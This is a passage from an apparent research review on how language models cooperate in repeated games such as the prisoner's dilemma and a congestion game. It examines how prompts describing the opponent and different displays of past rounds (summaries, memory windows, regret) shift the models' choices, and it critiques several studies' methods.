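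The experiment lasted ten generations. After each one, the better-performing half of the players survived, and new players wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. According to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation rose in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

These differences may be larger than those between single players, because a model's slight lean towards generosity or towards keeping resources can build up. If it leans towards generosity, for example, its players meet generous partners, and the survivors pass on advice that the same model then interprets. The results describe what happens when a model mostly plays copies of itself, and Vallinder and Hughes point out that mixed populations are far more likely in practice.

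Something other than selection may drive the rise in cooperation. Each new player rewrites the advice it receives, and a model might make it a little more generous every time, whether or not generous strategies had scored well. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't exclude this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore adds a neutral condition without selection. If cooperation rises just as much in that condition, high scores didn't cause the rise.

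### Telling a model that it faces itself

In all of these games, a model could learn about its opponent only from the opponent's moves. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) instead changed how the opponent was described to the model. They used a 20-round public goods game. In each round, each player receives 10 points and contributes between 0 and 10 of them to a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players.

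With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player. If both contribute everything, both end the round with 16 points, and if neither contributes, both keep 10. If only one contributes everything and the other contributes nothing, the contributor gets 8 and the other gets 18. If players can only contribute everything or nothing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

In Study 1, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. In one condition, the researchers told each model that its opponent was another AI agent. In the other, they gave the model's own name as the opponent's, so GPT-4o read that it was playing GPT-4o when it was still playing Claude. They also told each model to prioritise collective welfare or to maximise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination.

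For Study 2, they rephrased the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning, and no longer repeated the rules and the opponent's identity in every round. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when the prompt used its own name, for games in which both players had the same kind of instruction:

| Model | Study | Both collective | Both neutral | Both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
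| GPT-4o | 1 | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In Study 1, the name seems to move contributions towards the middle. Models contributed less under the collective instruction and more under the selfish one. Long and Teplica report that these changes carried over to Study 2 in slightly weaker form, but their data show much less agreement between the two studies. Across all nine pairings of instructions and all four models, the average size of the change fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. Its direction matched Study 1 in only 22 of 36 cases, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

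Study 3 used real self-play, with four copies of one model playing together for 50 games per condition, all with the same instruction. Under the collective instruction, using the model's name raised Claude Sonnet 4's contributions by up to 2.5 points, whereas it had lowered them before. Using the name also raised Llama 4's contributions by up to 1.5 points under that instruction, but lowered them under the selfish one. Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more under the selfish instruction when the name was used. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant change.

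The reversal for Claude may have a cause other than the description being true this time. The group also grew from two players to four, which cut a contributor's return from 0.8 to 0.4 points for each point contributed. All four copies read the same description, so each one responded to others that the description had also affected. A small shift in the first round could therefore grow over the next nineteen.

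The first round shows the prompt's effect most clearly because no player has moved yet. In Study 1, all the models except Llama 4 already differed by 2 to 3 points in that round, so something in the prompt must have caused the gap.

### Telling a model about its opponent's personality

A prompt can also tell a model what its opponent is like. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave each of two copies of the same model a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality and had them play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against each other. They used four models and five languages. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) used the same software for a similar experiment. Both papers report results for players that were told the other's personality and players that weren't.

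It isn't clear that the experiments included this comparison. According to both papers' methods sections, the players were unaware of each other's personalities. The prisoner's dilemma prompt that Proverbio and colleagues print gives the player its own personality but has no place for the opponent's. Buscemi and colleagues count eighteen versions of the game per model. Combining three sets of payoffs, three pairings of personalities, and two conditions for whether the players knew the number of rounds produces all eighteen, which leaves no room for a further condition.

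A graph of games with known and unknown lengths may have been mislabeled. Buscemi and colleagues switch between game length and the opponent's personality while describing the same graph. Proverbio and colleagues' paper has at least one other mismatch, since it lists Gemini 1.5 among its models but reports results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither paper states how much knowing the opponent's personality changed cooperation, and the comparison can't count as evidence that it did until someone checks the original prompts.

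The assigned personalities themselves affected play, though not always as their names suggest. In the experiment by Proverbio and colleagues, two "selfish" Mistral Large players ended with lower penalties than two "cooperative" ones. Each player received 2 penalty points for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection, so the selfish pairs must have cooperated more, and a player that knew its opponent's label would have expected the wrong behaviour.

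### Which explanations fit?

Long and Teplica suspect that models take account of the abilities they share with their opponent, because the models mention in some of their written reasoning that both players are similar AIs. A well-known argument supports cooperating with a similar player. Suppose you believe the other player will make the same move as you with probability *q*. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating then earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*). Cooperation is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since your move doesn't cause the other player's move.

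In the two-player public goods game, the similarity argument favours contributing if the other player gives at least a quarter of a point more for every point you give. With four players, each of the other three must give at least half a point more. Similarity should therefore never lower contributions, and it should encourage them more strongly with two players than with four. The results don't follow this pattern. In the two-player games of Study 2, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed less in 14 of 18 cases when the prompt used their own names, while Claude's clearest increase under the collective instruction came with four players. Some models may have reasoned about similarity in some games, but this can't be the main explanation for all the results.

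A possible error in the prompts could explain the largest increases. The main text quotes the selfish prompt from Study 1 with an instruction to maximise the player's own payoff, but in the appendix, the version with the model's name lacks that instruction. If the appendix shows the prompts as sent, Long and Teplica compared selfish players with neutral ones, which would be expected to give more. The printed prompts for Study 2 include the instruction in both conditions, and there the increases of 2 to 3 points for pairs of selfish players shrank to half a point or less or became decreases. The omission may be only a copying mistake in the appendix, and the published code could show which prompt was used. A missing selfish instruction wouldn't explain why the name lowered contributions under the collective instruction.

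The conditions also differ slightly in wording. In Studies 2 and 3, the anonymous prompt describes the model as playing "against" other AIs and calls them opponents, while the prompt with the name describes it as playing "with" them and says that "everyone" starts with 0 points. This friendlier wording could account for some of the increases in Study 3. In Study 2 it would have worked against the decreases for GPT-4o and Claude, so the name's own effect there may have been larger than the table shows. GPT-4's response to a remark about mistakes showed that a seemingly incidental sentence can have an effect this large.

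Chance is unlikely to explain the differences of 2 to 4 points in Study 1, which had 100 games per condition, but it is a much more plausible explanation for many of the small differences in Study 2. Long and Teplica found significant effects in only five or six of the nine pairings of instructions in their two-player studies, and in seven of twelve comparisons in Study 3.

Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that a model had recognised itself. The prompt states that GPT-4o's opponent is GPT-4o, but not that the player is the same model. Long and Teplica cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who found what they called self-cognition in only four of 48 models. In one passage of its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the name "Claude Sonnet 4" and concluded that it was playing "another AI", which might think differently from a human. No condition named a different model, so a reaction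 to the model's own name could equally be a reaction to any AI product's name.

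## What does each way of showing past rounds keep, add or leave out?

A model can learn about its opponent only from the prompt's description and the record of past rounds. Experimenters print that record in very different ways. Some displays leave out information that a strategy requires, while others contain the same information as each other but may still lead to different moves.

### Seven displays of the same three rounds

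Let A stand for cooperation and B for defection, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. In round 1 the model cooperated and the other player defected. In round 2 they did the reverse, and in round 3 both cooperated.

| Display | What the prompt for round 4 contains | Effect on the information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | The program's message for each round, with the model's actual reply after it ("A", then "B", then "A"), and finally the result of round 3 | Keeps everything, including any reasoning in the replies |
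| Sentences | "Round 1: you picked A and the other player picked B. You got 0 points and the other player got 5. Round 2: you picked B and the other player picked A. You got 5 points and the other player got 0. Round 3: you both picked A and got 3 points each." | Keeps every move |
| Table | Columns for round, your move, their move, your points, their points. Rows: 1, A, B, 0, 5; 2, B, A, 5, 0; 3, A, A, 3, 3 | Keeps every move |
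| Payoffs only | "Your points so far: 0, 5, 3." | Keeps every move, but in code |
| Totals and rates only | "After 3 rounds, each player has picked A 67% of the time and has 8 points." | Removes the order of the moves; adds computed figures |
| Model-written summary | "The other player defected first but has cooperated since. We may be settling into cooperation." | Removes whatever the model omits; adds interpretation |
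| Last two rounds only | "Round 2: you picked B and the other player picked A. Round 3: you both picked A." | Removes the older rounds |

The list of payoffs loses no information as long as the prompt also gives the rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player's four possible payoffs are all different, so each one identifies both moves. For example, a player gets 0 points only by cooperating while the other player defects. But the model has to work out the moves for each round, whereas the sentences state them.

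A transcript can contain more than the moves. If the model explained its choice in round 1, that explanation is still in the prompt in round 4, along with any plan or guess about the opponent. A table compiled by the program leaves out all this reasoning.

A model-written summary is the hardest display to classify because what it keeps depends on the model. It can also contain mistakes. If the program stores only the latest summary and has the model update it after every round, a detail lost in round 3 can't come back in round 8. A summary might also pass on a negative interpretation of past rounds without the moves behind it. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash agents played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, and the agents interpreted the past more negatively in their written reasoning as their memory grew longer. Applying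 this to summaries is a conjecture, since the evidence comes only from the agents' reasoning.

The word "summary" causes some confusion in this literature. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) classifies displays by three features: whether they include everyone's moves or only the model's own, whether they give payoffs or regret, and whether they use a full chat or a summary. The summary here is a cumulative record, typically a table, that the program compiles, so the results don't cover summaries that a model writes itself. All eight combinations keep the whole history, so the classification doesn't cover memory windows either.

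Regret is how many more points the best available move would have earned. Goodyear and colleagues used it in a game about choosing routes through a congested network. In a prisoner's dilemma, the model's regrets for the three rounds above would be 1, 0 and 2. Defecting always gives a regret of 0, whatever the other player did, so the list doesn't show the opponent's move in any round in which the model defected. It also marks every cooperative move as a mistake.

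### Playing tit-for-tat from totals

Two opponents can each cooperate in three of four rounds, one in the order CCCD and the other in the order DCCC. Tit-for-tat copies the last move, so it defects after CCCD and cooperates after DCCC. A display of totals describes both histories as "The other player has cooperated in 3 of 4 rounds." A model that reads only this sentence has the same probability of cooperating in both cases, so it can't play tit-for-tat. Totals leave out more information in longer games, since five cooperations in ten rounds can come in any of 252 orders.

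Adding the model's own totals partly solves this problem. A player could defect whenever the other player has defected more often than it has. If it does this from the start, it makes the same moves as tit-for-tat. But the rule can fail once the player has departed from it. Suppose the model cooperated in all four rounds. It then has 9 points and the other player has 14, whether the other player's moves were CCCD or DCCC, so the totals can't distinguish the two histories.

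A model might match the opponent's cooperation rate, cooperating with probability 3/4 after either history. Against the defect-once opponent, it would cooperate an average of about 72% of the time over ten rounds, compared with 90% for tit-for-tat. A researcher might call the model slower to forgive, although it is only responding to that rate, the one figure in the prompt.

A model shown only totals can still play grim trigger, defecting forever once the other player has defected, because the totals show whether that has happened. But totals make it difficult to respond to the other player's latest move.

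### Forgiveness from a short window

A memory window has the opposite effect, as the example of model X showed: a grim trigger player seemed to forgive the defect-once opponent as soon as round 1 dropped out of its prompt. Its cooperation rate over ten rounds depends on the length of the window:

| Rounds shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 10% |

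When model X sees only the last round, it plays tit-for-tat, because it can react only to a defection in that round. With so short a record, no player can follow grim trigger against this opponent unless it can infer an earlier defection from its own moves.

The window can also give a misleading picture of the model's own play. In round 5, a three-round window shows the model defecting and the other player cooperating in rounds 2 to 4, but omits the other player's defection in round 1. Model X cooperates because the prompt shows no defection by the other player. A model that copies its own recent moves would keep defecting and look unforgiving, even though it wasn't reacting to the defection in round 1.

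### The model's own earlier answers

Such copying is one reason displays with the same information might produce different moves. The tendency to repeat moves might be strongest with a transcript, where the earlier moves are the model's own replies.

Outside these games, there is good evidence that models rely too much on their earlier answers. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* describes a frequency bias in repeated-choice tasks.

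Given a history of 2 to 10 past choices, the models in this 2025 paper tended to repeat the most frequent option, even when another had better outcomes in that history. Further training with rewards reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In ordinary conversations, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found signs of over-reliance on earlier replies in roughly 14% of turns with GPT-5.2. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites a result that leaving out those replies recovers much of the accuracy lost by including them.

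Whom the prompt credits with an earlier answer also seems to matter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to a visible earlier answer, but this tendency almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model. If this also happens in games, the wording "you picked B" could encourage copying even without a transcript, and "Player 1 picked B" might weaken it. Copying remains a conjecture for the prisoner's dilemma, because nobody has shown it there.

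In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the prompt showed. They suspect that when one defection provokes another, the record fills with defections, which makes the model more likely to defect again. To separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length, they took an 80-round record of the trust game, in which a player who cooperates can be exploited, and replaced up to 78 rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models.

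The record stayed the same length, so its length can't explain the recovery. But the invented rounds changed both players' moves, showing the model and its partner cooperating. Even a player with no tendency to copy itself would treat such a partner better. A cleaner test would change only the model's own past moves.

When Liu and colleagues asked for a move without any written reasoning, cooperation generally fell less as the record grew. This counts somewhat against simple copying, because we'd expect models that were only continuing a pattern to copy at least as much without reasoning as with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets a model list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. The models may also have started fewer runs of defection when they didn't reason, which would have left them less to copy.

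### Counting, long records and the order of rounds

To use a complete record, a model has to find the relevant rounds and sometimes count them. Llama 2, an older model, miscounted point totals, and its odd play with the full record suggests that it also had trouble with long records.

However, a longer record doesn't always make a model play worse. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) showed six models either all earlier rounds of a 30-round game or only the last ten. They used two methods to estimate, from the moves, how many steps of reasoning about the opponent each model used. The full record gave the higher estimate in nine of the twelve comparisons, but GPT-4o's estimate was higher with ten rounds under both methods. Most of the differences were small, and a record of 30 rounds is still fairly short.

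In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined what models take from a record of past rounds by looking at their internal states. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played two-move games with random payoffs against an opponent that picked each move with a fixed probability. The prompt described every past round in sentences. Just before the model chose its move, the researchers recorded its internal state, which is a long list of numbers. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from those numbers.

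The probe's estimates were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked directly. So a model can misreport how often the opponent has made a move even though the information is available inside it. A wrong answer on a quiz about past rounds therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to read the record. But a similar statistical model that received only the raw history did almost as well as the probe, so the probe's success doesn't show that the language model had worked out the probabilities or was using them.

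When a probe was used in round 15 to decode the opponent's past moves from Llama 3.1 70B's internal states, the first and latest moves were the easiest to recover and those in the middle were the hardest. The defect-once opponent defects only in round 1, where the defection may be especially prominent. The same model might forgive a defection in round 6 more quickly than one in round 1, but this is a conjecture about its moves based on evidence about its internal states.

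New rounds also had less influence on the decoded estimates as the game went on. Sobotka and colleagues told the models that the opponent belonged to one of two types and compared each change in the estimate with the change that probability theory requires. Early changes were about the right size for Llama 3.1 70B, but later ones were too small. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and required changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. If a model processes a long record this way, its estimates could be slow to adjust when the opponent changes.

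In a task without an opponent, models' choices mostly followed the latest result. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times and showed them both options' payoffs after each choice. Depending on the model and display, 78% to 91% of choices went to the option that had just given the higher payoff, compared with 67% for people. This bias persisted even when every prompt listed the complete history.

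This shows that recency strongly affects choices, but those choices were not made in a game. It also seems to conflict with the finding that the first round is easy to decode. Both findings can hold if a model can retain information without using it to choose.

### From reading to acting

Sobotka and colleagues found a large gap of this kind. They used the decoded estimates of how often the opponent picks each move to calculate which move would earn the model more on average. Choosing that move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 34.4% for the model's own play. Acting on the estimates that the models stated would also have earned more than their own play.

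Part of the gap came from the labels. The model often gave the better move a probability above 90% when it was called A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was called B. The preference was for the letter A, not for the option listed first. In a prisoner's dilemma that always calls cooperation A, such a model would look more cooperative than it is, even if it used the record of past rounds well.

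A model may also have lost points because it was looking beyond the current round. The prompt said that players might adapt their strategies, while the calculation assumed an opponent that never reacts. That wouldn't explain the preference for A, but it is a reason to be careful about applying the calculation to the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the better reply to an opponent with fixed probabilities. The calculation would count every cooperative move as a failure to act on the record, even if the model cooperated deliberately.

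In the same study, the researchers added a computed figure, the decoded estimate, to the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably but didn't consistently improve their payoffs.

Running totals may have a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but this is mostly conjecture. A line such as "You have 8 points and the other player has 13" might encourage a model to catch up, although it could have calculated the same totals from a table. Ye and colleagues tested records with and without summary statistics and found effects that were small or varied between models.

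Newer models may be better at turning what they read into moves. For GPT-5.4 mini, Sobotka and colleagues used the model's stated estimates, since its internal states aren't public. The gap largely closed in games with two moves, like the prisoner's dilemma, but reopened in games with three.

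## How much does changing the display of past rounds alter a model's choices?

Changing the display can alter a model's choices greatly or not at all. In a traffic game played by copies of GPT-4o, 74% of players avoided a selfish shortcut with one display of past rounds and 2% did with another. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment with seven other models, lengthening the visible record from 2 rounds to 80 cut one model's cooperation rate from 92% to 21%, while five models stayed at 100%.

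### A traffic game with a costly shortcut

Goodyear and colleagues tested the eight displays in their classification on two traffic games. Eighteen copies of GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) acted as drivers, each choosing a route to the same destination in 40 consecutive rounds. Each driver received 400 points per round, minus the points charged for its route.

The simpler game has two routes. On each route, drivers lose 10 points for every driver on one stretch, including themselves, and always lose 210 on the other. If nine drivers take each route, everyone loses 300 points and keeps 100. A driver who switched would make the other route busier and lose 310, so an even split is an equilibrium.

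The other game adds a free link between the two routes, which lets drivers use both crowded stretches and skip both fixed charges. With only 18 drivers, the charge on a crowded stretch never exceeds 180 points, so the shortcut always saves at least 30 points over either ordinary route. In equilibrium everyone takes it, loses 360 points and keeps 40. The link therefore leaves every driver worse off than without it, which economists call Braess's paradox. The game resembles an 18-player prisoner's dilemma where taking the shortcut corresponds to defecting.

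The full chat included the model's own step-by-step reasoning, which the summary left out. "Everyone's routes" in the table below means how many drivers had taken each route. Here is how many of the 18 drivers took the shortcut in an average round:

| What the record reports | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's routes, own payoffs | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own routes, own payoffs | 8.3 | 15.9 |
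| Everyone's routes, own regrets | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own routes, own regrets | 17.5 | 17.7 |

In this game, reporting regrets made about as much difference as summarizing the chat, although Goodyear and colleagues describe the advantage of summaries as their clearest result. Averaged over the other two features, replacing the chat with a summary increased the number of drivers on the shortcut by 5.4, replacing payoffs with regrets increased it by 5.7, and leaving out other drivers' routes increased it by 4.1. The effects don't simply add up, because a summary added six to eight drivers in three of the four combinations of the other features but almost none when the chat already listed only the driver's own routes and regrets.

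Showing regret affects a model's choices because it practically identifies the right answer. The shortcut always has a regret of 0, and the other routes always have a regret of at least 30. Payoffs are harder to interpret because they also depend on how many other drivers chose each road.

Summaries mattered most in the game with two routes. With the full chat, drivers tended to crowd one route and then the other. This doesn't show in the average number of drivers per route, which was close to nine under almost every display. In an average round, only about 15% of drivers were on the quieter route, compared with about 40% when the prompt contained a summary and 50% in equilibrium. Drivers earn an average of 60 points when they split 15 and 3, and about 96 when they split 11 and 7.

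GPT-4o also switched routes less often with summaries, and less often when the prompt left out the other drivers' choices. Over the 40 rounds, the drivers moved closer to an even split with summaries but showed no clear trend with the full chat.

The reason the full chat did worse is less certain. Goodyear and colleagues observed that models reading it often considered only the latest round. One driver predicted that others would leave a crowded route and then decided to follow them. But they examined the reasoning of only one driver in one final round for each display, and they call these observations anecdotal.

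It is also unclear which feature of the summary helped, because it is shorter, arranges the rounds differently and leaves out the model's earlier reasoning. Testing a chat with bare one-word answers would show whether the reasoning was the problem. Ye and colleagues isolated the layout in the prisoner's dilemma by printing the same moves as a table or as sentences. All 18 drivers had the same display, so each driver's reaction to it changed the record that the others read next. If the display changed for only one driver, the effect on that driver could be much smaller. None of the displays dropped older rounds.

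### Closer to equilibrium, further from cooperation

The displays that best helped GPT-4o find the equilibrium of the shortcut game also lowered the group's payoffs. If avoiding the shortcut counts as cooperation, GPT-4o cooperated 74% of the time with a full chat that reported everyone's routes and payoffs, and 2% of the time with a summary of its own routes and regrets. A researcher testing strategic skill would call the summary the better display, but one testing cooperation could describe GPT-4o as public-spirited or selfish, depending on the display.

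However, the 74% isn't good evidence of public spirit. Under that display, the number of drivers on each ordinary route varied widely around its average of six or seven, which looks more like herding than a stable agreement to avoid the shortcut. One driver favoured an ordinary route because nobody had used it in the previous round. A model can look cooperative because the display makes it harder to work out its best move.

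In a 2009 experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, an average of 14.8 out of 18 people playing the same games took the shortcut. Under the instructions adapted from that experiment, players are told how many drivers chose each route and what their own payoff was. When GPT-4o had this information, only 4.7 drivers took the shortcut with the full chat and 10.9 with the summary. GPT-4o came closest to human play, with 15.9 drivers taking the shortcut, when it saw a summary of its own routes and payoffs, although a different display brought it closest to the equilibrium.

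The effect of a clearer display is even harder to predict in a prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain end. The shortcut game has one equilibrium, and its length was given in the prompt. A prisoner's dilemma that is likely to continue also has cooperative equilibria, so a model that understood it better could move towards either cooperation or defection.

### Summaries in a task without an opponent

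Earlier evidence for summarizing past rounds came from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked models to press one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button gave a point 60% of the time and the others 40%. To do well, a player has to try the buttons often enough to find the best one and then mostly press it.

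One study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B on a task in which the model repeatedly chose a button to press for a reward. Some prompts listed every past press and its reward, while others gave only the number of presses and the average reward for each button. Only GPT-4 succeeded, and only when the prompt combined this summary with a hint to explore and a repeated request to reason step by step.

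To check how much the averages contributed, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran 40 longer games with them and 40 with the complete list, keeping the hint and the request to reason in both. GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of five games with the list (12%) and one game with the averages (3%). A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The median reward was higher with the list (0.65 compared with 0.54, on a scale where always pressing the best button scores 1 on average), but the researchers consider rewards too noisy to be conclusive in experiments of this size.

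The averages didn't help by themselves either. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button in five of ten games when it saw the list and in six of ten when it saw the averages. So the result supports combining the averages, hint and reasoning more than it supports summaries in general.

Newer models have less need for a program to do their arithmetic. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) gave models an unsummarised history and asked which option had earned the most on average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the history grew longer, while GPT-5 models did well and GPT-5 mini performed perfectly. The models didn't have to decide how long to keep exploring, as they would in a full bandit problem.

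Summaries can still help models explore. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), periodically replacing the transcript with a short summary could improve results by making models search more widely and settle less quickly on a poor solution. But in one task, the summary listed all earlier queries, the best result so far and the remaining options, so the model may have benefited from seeing what it hadn't tried rather than from reading a shorter prompt. The experiment also had no opponent, so there were no motives for a summary to misrepresent.

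Averages suit a bandit problem because the player's past presses don't affect the buttons' rewards. The order of those presses doesn't matter, so the averages keep all the information the player needs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of summary can be badly misleading.

Suppose a model plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and defects only in round 5. It earns 5 points in that round, 0 in round 6, when it cooperates and tit-for-tat retaliates, and 3 in each of the other eight rounds. A bandit-style summary would read "Cooperate: chosen 9 times, average 2.7 points. Defect: chosen once, average 5 points." Defecting looks almost twice as good, although it lowered the model's total from 30 points to 29, because the average for cooperation includes the 0 that the defection caused in round 6.

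### Longer records and less cooperation

Liu and colleagues varied the memory window, while keeping the layout the same, in four social dilemmas. Their prompt showed between 0 and 80 past rounds, told the players that another round would follow with 99% probability, and asked them to maximise their long-run payoff. The researchers ran each setting three times. These are the cooperation rates with 2 and with 80 visible rounds:

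| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
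| Mistral 7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and the player who claims less earns a bonus at the other's expense. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

Liu and colleagues report a "memory curse", in which longer memory reduces cooperation, in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table supports this count, and cooperation fell by more than 10 percentage points in 16 of the 18. But only two of the 18 come from the prisoner's dilemma, and Mistral's fall there was modest. The evidence that longer memory damages cooperation therefore comes mostly from the other three games.

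The five models that stayed at 100% may still be affected by long records. They almost never defected in self-play, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react if a long record contained an old defection. An opponent that defected once on purpose would have tested this.

GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell long before the visible record reached 80 rounds. It cooperated 99% of the time with one visible round, 85% with three, 36% with five and 23% with ten. Most of the drop therefore occurred within the length of an ordinary ten-round test. A researcher who showed this model three rounds and another who showed it ten would have reached opposite conclusions about how cooperative it is, though neither window is unusually long.

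Very short windows can also produce odd results. In the traveller's dilemma, Llama 4 Scout cooperated in 0.4% of rounds when it saw one past round and in 99% when it saw two. The change in play was smaller than these rates imply. With one past round shown, the average payoff was 4.0 out of a possible 5, so the copies had evidently settled on claiming 4 instead of 5, which counts as a complete failure to cooperate under this measure.

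Gemma 3 12B cooperated in only 2.7% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it saw no past rounds, compared with 100% when it saw one. Defecting makes strategic sense when neither player can see what happened before, because neither can reward cooperation or punish defection, and defecting earns a higher payoff in every round. But Gemma behaved this way only when the prompt asked it to reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it cooperated in 99.9% of rounds even though it saw no past rounds.

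When models saw many past rounds, the effect of written reasoning varied greatly between them. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9% of the time with written reasoning and 100% without it. Removing written reasoning helped GPT-OSS-20B much less in the prisoner's dilemma, where its cooperation without reasoning still fell from 85% with five visible rounds to 25% with 80.

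The results without reasoning look wrong for the three-round window. In the public goods game, Gemma contributed in 79% of rounds with that window and 0% with every other. With reasoning, it contributed in 71% of rounds with the three-round window. Several other models show a similar jump at the same window without reasoning, so the researchers may have accidentally left reasoning on in those runs. This wouldn't affect the comparison between the 2-round and 80-round windows.

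Liu and colleagues also put players with short and long records in the same game, which tests the display better than giving everyone the same window. In the public goods game, one copy of GPT-OSS-20B that saw 2 past rounds played with two copies that saw 80, and it cooperated 33 percentage points more often than they did. Worse treatment can't explain why the copies with long records cooperated less, because their co-players were more cooperative on average than those of the copy with the short record.

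Llama 4 Scout showed a similar gap of 28 points in the trust game, but that result is harder to interpret. In this version of the game, one player gets 20 points for exploiting the other, while the other gets only 6 for doing the same, less than the 10 points for mutual cooperation. This difference between the roles could cause a gap unless each role had the long record equally often.

Training can remove much of the effect. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. The model then contributed in 99.9% of rounds when it could see 80 past rounds, up from 50%, and its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 85% to 100%. The researchers see this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

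### How general is the effect?

Other experiments gave mixed results on whether a longer record lowers cooperation. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, cooperation among Gemini agents with long memory collapsed when the researchers gave them different personalities, but remained broadly intact without them. In the test by Fontana and colleagues, Llama 2 cooperated more with an opponent that always defected when the prompt showed the full record than when it showed ten rounds.

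*CoopEval* (2026) includes a small test with newer models, including GPT-5.2. In a prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of continuing, showing three past rounds instead of two lowered the average payoff across six models from 1.85 to 1.77. All six earned slightly less with the longer window. But with a 70% chance of continuing, the three-round average was higher, at 1.86, even though a shorter expected game should make cooperation harder to sustain. Differences of this size may therefore be mostly noise.

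These payoffs can't be converted into cooperation rates without knowing the moves behind them, and neither measure is comparable to a failure to find the best button in a bandit problem. The traffic game and the prisoner's dilemma can be roughly compared, because both results can be expressed as the share of choices that favour the group. The largest difference between displays in the traffic game was about 72 percentage points. The largest change between 2 and 80 visible rounds in the prisoner's dilemma was about the same, and it would be larger if the comparison included prompts with one past round or none. But the prisoner's dilemma figure comes from the most affected of seven models, and the median change between 2 and 80 rounds was zero.

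## Does the effect of the history display depend on the opponent?

The effect of the history display probably depends on the opponent for some models. When Ye and colleagues varied both in the same experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more to a change of display against scripts than against a copy of itself, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite. GPT-5.2 reacted about equally in both settings, and DeepSeek V3.2 hardly reacted in either. Many of these differences are small, and chance could explain some of them.

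### Four displays and five opponents

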